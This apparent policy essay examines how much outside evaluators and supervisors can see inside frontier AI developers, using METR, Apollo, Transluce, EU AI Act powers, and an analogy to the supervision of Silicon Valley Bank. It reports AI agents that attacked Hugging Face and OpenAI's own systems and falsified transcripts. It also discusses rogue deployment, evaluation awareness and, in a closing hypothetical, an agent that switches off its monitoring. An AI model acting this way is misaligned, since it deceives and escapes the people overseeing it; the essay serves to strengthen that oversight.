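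A developer first asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision after consulting other officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that the threshold comes from classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access and help it choose the trusted partners who will receive the model next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may be earlier than the public release.

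The longest period under the American framework is 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days, which is close to the shortest that the EU Code suggests for most tests. The threshold is also narrow, so a model with modest hacking skills but dangerous knowledge of biology might not qualify.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, and EY expects compulsory clearance would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government sets conditions for its own suppliers. But Mondaq suggests participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

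The administration kept the resulting framework confidential. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but said the government must disclose the framework's standards, structure and operation. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own law.

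The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which threats concern the NSA. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. Outsiders can't judge how much protection the review provides without knowing which risks the government tests for and what officials do when they find a problem. A developer's board might also give the review too much weight and treat 30 days of cyber testing as an evaluation of all the model's risks.

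### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these checks depend on a release. Illinois and New York require a developer to publish how far evaluators took part only when it deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company that uses a model solely to write its own code and run its own experiments never has to publish that report. The federal framework's 30-day period is also tied to an upcoming release.

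A model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. It may have access to the company's code and computing power, and it may help build its successor. For example, the Claude models in the incidents that Anthropic reported were being tested, not used by customers.

The EU Code covers such models in part. A signatory must assess risk throughout a model's life and may develop or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. But the routine tests during development can be "lighter-touch", and the duty to bring in outside evaluators applies only to full assessments. The European Commission's chapter requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. A worrying result in a routine test can lead to an earlier one, though the developer decides whether the result is worrying enough.

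All three American states require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. A public authority at least learns from them that a risk exists. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and none of the three laws requires an outsider to test the model.

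Illinois will narrow the gap from 2028. A developer's framework there must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the auditor will examine duties that include the quarterly summaries. The auditor can therefore check whether the company followed its own rules for a model it never released. The audit may still come too late. If a company finishes training a model in February and spends the spring using it to build another, an auditor who arrives in December can establish whether staff ran the promised tests, but by then the second model may also be in use.

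## What external evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Laws and agreements that bring in external evaluators mostly let the developer decide how much the evaluators see. Two evaluators may both report finding no serious danger, even though one used the public version of a model and the other spent weeks reading the company's internal records. Developers usually also have some say over what evaluators publish.

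### What each level of access can support

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur break into a company's network, and that its staff would notice if the model tried to break into the developer's own systems.

An evaluator with an ordinary account can ask the product for help with a break-in. If the product gives useful help, the developer's claim that its model can't usefully help amateurs is false, and anyone can repeat the test. If the product refuses, the evaluator learns much less, because a separate filter may have blocked a request that the model could have answered. Public access is therefore better for proving a danger than for ruling one out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments in January 2026 still relied on public products and information. It adds that public information rarely shows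 the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

A developer can go further by switching off the filters and supplying a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so that it attempts tasks it would normally refuse. If skilled testers still can't get this version to break into a practice network, that is real evidence that the model lacks the skill. The evidence is stronger if they can also read the model's raw reasoning, the text it generates while working through a problem, which products usually hide or summarize. The reasoning may show that the model misread the instructions or recognized a test and held back, in which case its low score understates what it can do. Before relying on this reasoning, evaluators need to know whether the developer trained the model to make it look harmless.

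Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release can't settle the risk. First, models can pose a danger while they are still in internal use. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert. Third, a model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave differently in ordinary use.

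To check whether staff would notice a break-in, an evaluator needs the company's monitoring records, its internal documents and conversations with its engineers. For example, the written policy may be that software checks everything the model does, while the logs have a three-week gap and an engineer explains that one team was exempt. Each kind of evidence is weak alone, since policies describe intentions, logs can be incomplete, and employees may be mistaken or reluctant to criticize their employer. An evaluator with all three can compare them and draw some conclusions about how the company manages the risk, at least for the teams and months examined.

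Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access to internal records, which can contain trade secrets and details that would help someone attack the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

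### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors with very different access can reach similar-sounding conclusions, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor still takes on trust | Position in January 2026 |
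|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of what the company says about the system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Fewer company statements, but still those the auditor can't check | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | That the company is not carrying out a serious deception | Not yet feasible |
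| AAL-4 | The same range, continuously | Very little, since the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model a developer supplies and accept the developer's word that customers will get the same one. At AAL-2, the auditor would examine more of the evidence behind such statements, as well as risks outside the tested system, including those from the company's own use of its models. The added evidence matters for the claim about break-ins, which an auditor can't judge from the model alone.

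Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for technical and organizational reasons. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4. An auditor can read every file a company hands over and still not know whether it withheld others. To rule that out, the auditor would need an independent way to establish that the logs are complete and that no undisclosed model is running on the company's computers. The auditor would also have to keep checking as the models change, without exposing the company's secrets. There are too few auditors even for less ambitious work, and Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in their number as one of the field's most urgent needs.

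They also want each audit report to state the conditions under which its findings hold. Since developers keep changing their models, the findings should lapse when those conditions change.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that would do this auditing, so they have an interest in deeper access. But the levels are useful even to someone who suspects that these authors are asking for too much. A board that receives an AAL-1 report can see that it contains little information about the rest of the company, and can decide whether that is enough.

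### Four companies and a silent exit

METR tried assessing whole companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

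That conclusion depends on several kinds of access. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it tested the most capable internal models each company had at the time. The companies also let it read the models' raw reasoning, which can give evidence of motive. To judge opportunity, it used non-public information from the companies about how they used and monitored their agents. An evaluator with access only to a public product could have said something about means but very little about opportunity.

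METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

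Any of the companies could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore have read an unfavorable private report and left, and readers would never have known that it took part. This arrangement favors the developer over the public, because a published set of assessments may leave out the worst one. It may also have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in a process that none of them had tried before.

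Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note in the text.

METR itself left some things out. It says it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims an evaluator can't defend is good practice, but METR says its need for good working relationships also affected these decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

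Readers can give some weight to what METR's report says about the four companies as a group, because METR had unusual access and chose its own wording. They can't reliably tell from it which company is safest, or whether a detail is missing because it was unimportant or because a company objected.

### The GPT-5 checklist

The terms were tighter in 2025, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed what it published. METR examined the risks that the model might automate AI research, copy itself and survive outside human control, or sabotage its developer's work.

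METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions depended on, and asked the company to confirm them. Such a checklist helps when an evaluator can see how a model behaves but not how the company made it. For example, an evaluator may find no sign of sabotage in a model's reasoning but be unable to tell on its own whether training had rewarded the model for hiding such signs.

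A company's written answer is better than an unstated assumption because readers can see which parts of the conclusion rest on the company's word, and an employee who knows an answer is wrong has something specific to correct. But METR still had to take the answers on trust, which would put such an assessment near the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' scale. METR got far more information about the companies themselves for the Frontier Risk Report, although much of it came from the companies' own descriptions.

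### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a test of hacking skills coordinated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, describe the investigation and its terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026).

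The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The original plan was two days at the end of July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators needed this because they relied on AI to read most of the evidence.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven narrow questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A board can therefore learn a great deal from the report about one week in July, but little about whether the company has fixed the problem.

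For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way can show how agents carried out an attack, but not how typical those agents were. After METR noted in a draft that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. These came from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main communication channel.

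METR then checked how complete the new collection was. It took 100 random messages from a separate record of the agents' communications and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it could see a little over 90% of the activity. Checks like this help an outsider avoid relying entirely on a company's word, although here both sets of records came from OpenAI. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only obvious, small-scale cases and could not rule out others.

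The investigators also couldn't run the main model, an internal research model whose copies made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI had a reasonable motive for disabling a model that had just led an attack, but the investigators could only read what the model had done. They couldn't give it the same task with one instruction changed and see whether it attacked again, which is the natural way to find out what caused the behavior.

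OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, which covered almost everything the investigators learned. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes in the text, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

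### The dispute over independence

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the METR and Redwood report independent, but the forecaster Peter Wildeford disputed this. Other critics pointed out that the company under investigation had set the dates, agreed the questions and supplied the records, and that it could redact the report. The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to any future incident. Some critics wanted outsiders to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's consent.

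OpenAI twice extended the investigators' access when the first arrangements proved inadequate. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI had picked flattering evidence and hoped nobody would notice, since a company doing that would have had little reason to hand over four times as many transcripts after the investigators complained. The extensions also suggest that evaluators' right to describe the limits of their access has some practical effect, because a developer may prefer to supply missing data rather than have its absence reported publicly.

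However, OpenAI offered both extensions at its own discretion. They provided more data on the same seven questions and did not change OpenAI's redaction rights. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected how it drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. It also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its substantive claims.

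The critics are right that the investigators did not control what they investigated and did not fully control what they could publish. The investigators did reach their own conclusions, and published some that embarrassed OpenAI, so "independent" accurately describes their analysis but is misleading for the investigation as a whole. The public still knows much more about the incident than it would have learned from OpenAI's account alone, and it also knows how the investigation was limited.

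### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research points out that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with about the same access as employees. According to Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the pledge on 12 September.

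OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments differ considerably. METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If so, Goodfire adds to OpenAI's internal lines of defense rather than providing an extra check on them.

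The publishing terms are in some ways better than the summer's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

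Like the GPT-5 checklist, this rule turns an informal statement into one that the company has to stand behind. It should also prevent an evaluator from publishing an engineer's mistaken guess. But it gives the company some control over the evidence that outsiders most need from interviews. If an engineer says that colleagues routinely ignore a certain alert and nothing in the records confirms it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

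Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts, and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing the refusals is a modest but useful protection, since readers can see where the evaluator wanted to look.

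At least one of the models Transluce will examine is internal to OpenAI, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models. Transluce reports its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also internal. Under these terms, an evaluator who found that an internal model was dangerous could tell the board committee but not the public.

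Mowshowitz welcomes the program and notes that nobody forced it on OpenAI, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Several AI safety researchers said the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presents the assessments as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though the two have not settled the details.

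Apollo's access falls furthest short of what its questions require. Its team of six is due to spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." With that access, Apollo might find that this part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could not establish that no model had attempted it anywhere in the company.

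## What supervisors can see of internal risk assessments, board papers and risk staff

METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate with OpenAI over which records they could read and which employees' statements they could publish. Banks can't negotiate such terms with their supervisors, who routinely read internal risk reports and board minutes and question the people who wrote them. No authority has such broad access to a frontier developer, although the European Commission has had some similar powers since August 2026.

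### How examiners see inside a bank

The largest American banks have resident examiners, government staff who work full time on one bank and often have desks in its offices. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and one of several bank supervisors, assigns a dedicated team to each bank with assets of $100 billion or more. Between formal examinations, the team meets managers regularly, reads the risk reports those managers use, and draws on the work of internal auditors. The Federal Reserve also examines the same subject at several banks at once, which may show that a practice one bank's staff consider normal is unusual among the others.

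Supervisors learn most when they combine these kinds of access. Board minutes record what directors heard and whether they discussed it. Internal audit reports list weaknesses that the bank already knows about and how long it has left them unfixed. In a private meeting, a risk officer can add that managers softened a risk report before the board saw it. If the officer describes six months of broken limits that the minutes never mention, the examiner has found both the breaches and a failure to tell the board about them or to record what it was told.

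British supervisors can also order a "skilled person" review under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The supervisor sets the questions, an outside specialist investigates them inside the firm and reports to the supervisor, and the firm pays. This gives the supervisor expertise it lacks, which would be valuable in AI. However, supervisors' access has gaps even in banking. Arndorfer and Minto note that Hong Kong's supervisor could commission reports from a bank's external auditor but had no direct right to see the auditor's working papers.

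Confidentiality rules make it safer for banks to be candid with their supervisors. Supervisors treat examination reports and ratings as confidential, and American banks generally may not disclose them without permission. Federal law also lets a bank show its supervisor a privileged document, such as its lawyers' advice, without losing the privilege against anyone else. Without these rules, a bank that admitted a serious weakness might face a lawsuit or a rush of withdrawals. But secrecy prevents depositors and investors from learning that a supervisor is worried, so they depend on the supervisor to act.

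### The supervisor as assessor and collaborator

A supervisor that can demand documents still can't easily require an internal auditor to volunteer a suspicion. Arndorfer and Minto would therefore have one supervisory team assess internal audit and another collaborate with it, so that the head of audit could raise an early concern with someone who isn't assessing the department.

Arndorfer and Minto also want the law to protect internal auditors who disclose confidential information in good faith, as it already protects external auditors in some countries. They expect that without this protection, internal auditors would withhold information and the model would not improve what supervisors know.

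Separate teams would still need a rule for serious disclosures. If the collaborators pass everything to the assessors, audit chiefs will soon treat both teams with the same caution. If they pass on nothing, the supervisor may give a good rating to a department that has privately admitted it can't cope. As a compromise, the collaborators could report anything that seriously endangers the bank but keep early drafts and tentative doubts within their own team. Arndorfer and Minto call for standards that balance the roles but don't draft any.

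Regular meetings don't guarantee frankness either. Arndorfer and Minto describe a survey in which British external auditors rated the vast majority of their dealings with the supervisor as only "reasonable". In some cases, both sides thought they could have shared information more frankly.

### What examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and its parent company grew to more than $200 billion in assets. The bank put much of the money into bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. They rushed to do so on 9 March 2023, and California's regulator closed the bank the next morning.

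The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision on 28 April. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), the review was written by staff who had not directly supervised the bank, had full access to the supervisory record and could interview colleagues. They had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had done too little about those they did identify, even though an institution investigating itself may be lenient.

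When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, not counting four on consumer protection. That was about three times the number at similar banks, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. The oldest finding dated from June 2019 and concerned the second line of defense for the bank's technology. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes how examiners had also seen much of what later brought the bank down.

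| When | What examiners saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | The bank repeatedly broke its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk | Raised related concerns informally at most |
| November 2021 | Unrealistic stress tests and a weak plan for raising emergency cash | Issued six findings but still considered the bank's cash position sound |
| May 2022 | Inadequate board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings and lowered the bank's ratings in August |
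| Summer 2022 | The bank's new stress test showed a cash shortfall, which reached about $18 billion over 30 days | Accepted that the 30-day shortfall was "operational" |
| October 2022 | Managers changed the test's assumptions, cutting the cash it required by about $13 billion | Planned to examine the changes in 2023 |
| November 2022 | The bank's model had predicted rising interest income, but income fell | Issued a finding and planned a lower rating, which the bank never received |

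The broken limit capped how much long-run value the bank would lose if interest rates rose. Managers paid more attention to the effect on income over the next year. In April 2022 they assumed that depositors would keep their money at the bank for longer, which improved the long-run measure without removing any risk. The board's risk committee heard about the broken limit, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did.

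The reviewers worked partly from internal board papers, some of which examiners may not have read at the time. More access to board papers might have shown examiners how little the directors knew. But examiners did not need it to discover the breaches, which were evident in three successive annual examinations.

### Why supervisors acted slowly

Examiners had scrutinized the bank less because of its good ratings, though closer scrutiny might have overturned them. They rated its liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when customers wanted it, as "Strong" until 2021, so they reviewed it only lightly. One examiner covered interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, sometimes along with liquidity and the bank's models, in two or three weeks. After the bank moved to the team for larger banks in 2021, the new supervisors considered a full examination of interest-rate risk but postponed it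 to the third quarter of 2023.

The new team did recognize that the bank was badly managed. By November 2021 it was considering a "deficient" rating for governance, but the previous team had called the bank satisfactory in May. Supervisors decided that they needed more evidence and did not send the bank the lower rating until August 2022. They then began drafting an informal enforcement agreement, which several agencies and their lawyers had to review. The agreement was still a draft when the bank failed almost seven months later.

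Staff told the reviewers that they had also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this. In 2021 they warned the bank that an agreement about its technology was coming, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Supervisors also treated the bank's strong profits and lack of losses as reasons to worry less about its controls. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended new guidance requiring examiners to consider future risks as well as financial indicators. An AI supervisor could make a similar mistake by treating a year without accidents as proof that a developer's safeguards worked.

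In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that examiners had been assertive enough, but about the wrong risks. The open findings partly support this. Thirteen concerned technology, data or information security, and only one concerned interest rates. However, six concerned liquidity, including the bank's poor preparations for raising cash in an emergency. On liquidity, examiners had identified the right weakness but failed to get it fixed in time.

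The Federal Reserve's internal oversight did not correct them. Staff at its headquarters rated the San Francisco branch's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022 and praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank. Some of the same headquarters staff helped decide the bank's ratings, so they were assessing work they had taken part in. The Federal Reserve therefore had within its own staff the conflict between assessor and collaborator that Arndorfer and Minto describe.

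Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that examiners can have ample access and legal powers and still let a known danger grow. We can't infer from it how often supervision works, because it is a single case, and banks that quietly fixed their problems after an examination get no such review.

### What the EU can demand from AI developers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to supply the documentation the Act makes it keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether it complies (European Commission, *Article 91*). That could include an internal risk assessment the developer never meant to publish. The Commission must state the purpose and deadline of its request, and it can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum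 fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the documents aren't enough, or independent scientists advising the Commission raise an alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Article's text, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, allows the Commission to request access "including source code". The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, goes much further and lists access to the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) and to the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access to the model that the developer's employees have, and more if necessary. The official text on EUR-Lex requires the access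 to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

On paper, the Commission can compel deeper access to a model than Transluce or Apollo obtained by agreement. It can also tell a developer to stop logging what the evaluators do where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because a developer that read the logs might learn which dangers the Commission was testing for. But stopping the logging removes a record that could reveal whether an evaluator had misused the access.

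Neither article mentions board papers. The Commission could probably obtain the minutes of a meeting at which directors accepted a particular risk by arguing that it needed them to assess compliance. It would find it harder to justify a standing request for everything the board reads, which a bank examiner can routinely make.

The articles also give the Commission no express power to interview employees. Authorized representatives or lawyers answer an Article 91 request on the company's behalf. According to Christoph, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to a model. This dialogue is the closest equivalent to a bank examiner's meeting with risk staff, but the developer can presumably choose whom to send. Employees who want to speak without their managers can use the Whistleblower Tool described in the European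 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The tool helps only if an employee already suspects a violation and decides to report it, whereas an examiner who asks routine questions may learn about a problem whose importance the employee hasn't recognized.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

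Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission was ready to take every necessary step to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation under Article 92 by early December.

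The EU AI Office has few people to conduct evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Federal Reserve had 15 full-time staff supervising Silicon Valley Bank alone in December 2022, and its review still judged its resources for that bank insufficient. Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a think tank, that the AI Office have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

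A small office has to choose what to examine. Christoph notes that the Commission promises more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice and expects to send more information requests to those that don't. This rewards companies for signing and saves time. It could also repeat the mistake supervisors made with Silicon Valley Bank, whose liquidity they examined less closely because it had a good reputation, which left that reputation intact.

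The AI Office also both advises developers and enforces the rules, two roles that Arndorfer and Minto wanted to separate. According to the European Commission, the office held technical dialogues with developers for a year before enforcement began, to improve how they assessed and reduced risk. A developer that admitted a weakness in those talks may now worry about being fined for it. With so few specialists, the office may struggle to assign different people to advice and enforcement, but it could at least tell developers in advance how it will use what they disclose.

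The Commission can avoid the delay that held up the enforcement agreement in San Francisco, because its implementing act allows urgent interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order to keep a model off the market. For these measures, the Commission needs only prima facie evidence of a breach, meaning evidence that would establish one unless the developer rebuts it.

### California's summaries of internal risk

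California's SB 53 gives officials a much narrower view. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law lets them submit these summaries confidentially and limits access to officials who need the information.

Suppose a developer lets an unreleased model write code for its successor, and its staff conclude that the model might evade monitoring. A summary of their assessment could alert the state months before any customer used either model, but officials would see the conclusion without the test results behind it. The developer might also judge the risk low because it believed its monitoring software covered every team, while one engineer knew of an exception. The office would have no power under SB 53 to read the logs, examine the model or question that engineer.

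| Material | American bank examiners | European Commission, under Articles 91 and 92 | California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessments | Read routinely | Obtainable if necessary to assess compliance | The developer's summary, for internal use only |
| Board papers | Read routinely | Not mentioned; specific papers are probably obtainable | No access |
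| Risk staff and internal auditors | Regular meetings, including private ones | No express power to interview them | No power to interview them |
| The system that creates the risk | Accounts, holdings and risk models | The AI model, including its code and weights | No access |

The Commission's strongest powers over an AI developer concern the model, while a bank examiner's powers extend to the whole organization. Direct access to the model is valuable because the Commission can test some of the developer's claims itself instead of relying on reports. It helps less in finding out, for example, whether managers overruled the risk team before a launch.

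### What access can cost

A developer's lawyers may write candidly about whether a model's risks break the law. If the company gives this advice to an authority, someone suing the company may argue that the advice is no longer privileged. American banking law lets banks keep privilege over documents they give their supervisors, but AI developers have no equivalent general protection. The EU's highest court held in a 2010 competition case involving the chemicals company Akzo Nobel that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers were not privileged, and developers may fear the same treatment under the AI Act. But a broad privilege would tempt companies to send every worrying test result through a lawyer to keep it from supervisors. A sensible rule would protect legal advice but not the test results it discusses.

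Trade secrets are a bigger problem in AI than in most industries because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. The implementing act requires the Commission's experts to protect confidential material, and the Commission to consider their information security before appointing them. Testing the model on the developer's own computers would further reduce the risk of theft, since the weights would not have to be moved elsewhere.

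Even careful authorities sometimes publish what they have collected. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve judged it in the public interest to release supervisory material that it normally keeps confidential. The release showed outsiders where supervision had gone wrong, but it also reminded bank staff that a private admission might become public after a disaster.

Staff may write less down if supervisors can read internal documents, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. An engineer who now writes to a colleague, "I think this model knows when we're testing it," might phone instead if a supervisor could read the message. The supervisor and the developer's own risk team would then both miss the warning. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, although Arndorfer and Minto cite evidence that bankers don't always gain by disclosing information.

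Staff may also write internal papers with the supervisor in mind. When the Federal Reserve's reviewers read Silicon Valley Bank's internal papers from August 2022, they thought management had concentrated on answering supervisors' findings and meeting new rules instead of managing the bank's risks. Poor management may explain this better than fear of examiners. Still, a tidy plan for closing 31 findings can give directors a false sense of progress.

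An AI supervisor could limit the damage by requiring a written record of major decisions, including any objections from risk staff, and promising not to punish a company merely because an employee raised a concern that proved wrong. The promise could not cover a company that ignored a well-founded warning. A supervisor could also rely more on test results and monitoring logs, which software produces even when employees are reluctant to be candid. It would still need to talk to the people who run the tests to understand the logs, and neither the Commission nor California has an express power to require those people to answer questions.

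## How outside findings reach boards and risk committees

A board committee can question anyone who works for a frontier developer, a power that neither the European Commission nor California expressly has. But directors need a reason to ask, and a worrying finding from an outside evaluator may pass through half a dozen employees before it reaches them. Each of those employees can delay it, soften it or fail to pass it on.

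### From the evaluator's draft to the boardroom

Suppose a developer plans to release a coding agent in three weeks. An outside evaluator gives the agent 60 tasks in which the developer's monitoring software slows it down, and in nine of them the agent switches the monitoring off and finishes the task. It does nothing harmful in any of them. But the finding undermines the developer's argument for releasing the agent, which assumes that the monitoring would catch harmful behavior.

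The evaluator's own staff are the first people who can weaken a finding. They might spend ten days on extra runs to measure the rate more precisely, which is good science but uses up half the time left before launch. They might also put the result on page 30 under a bland heading because they hope the company will invite them back.

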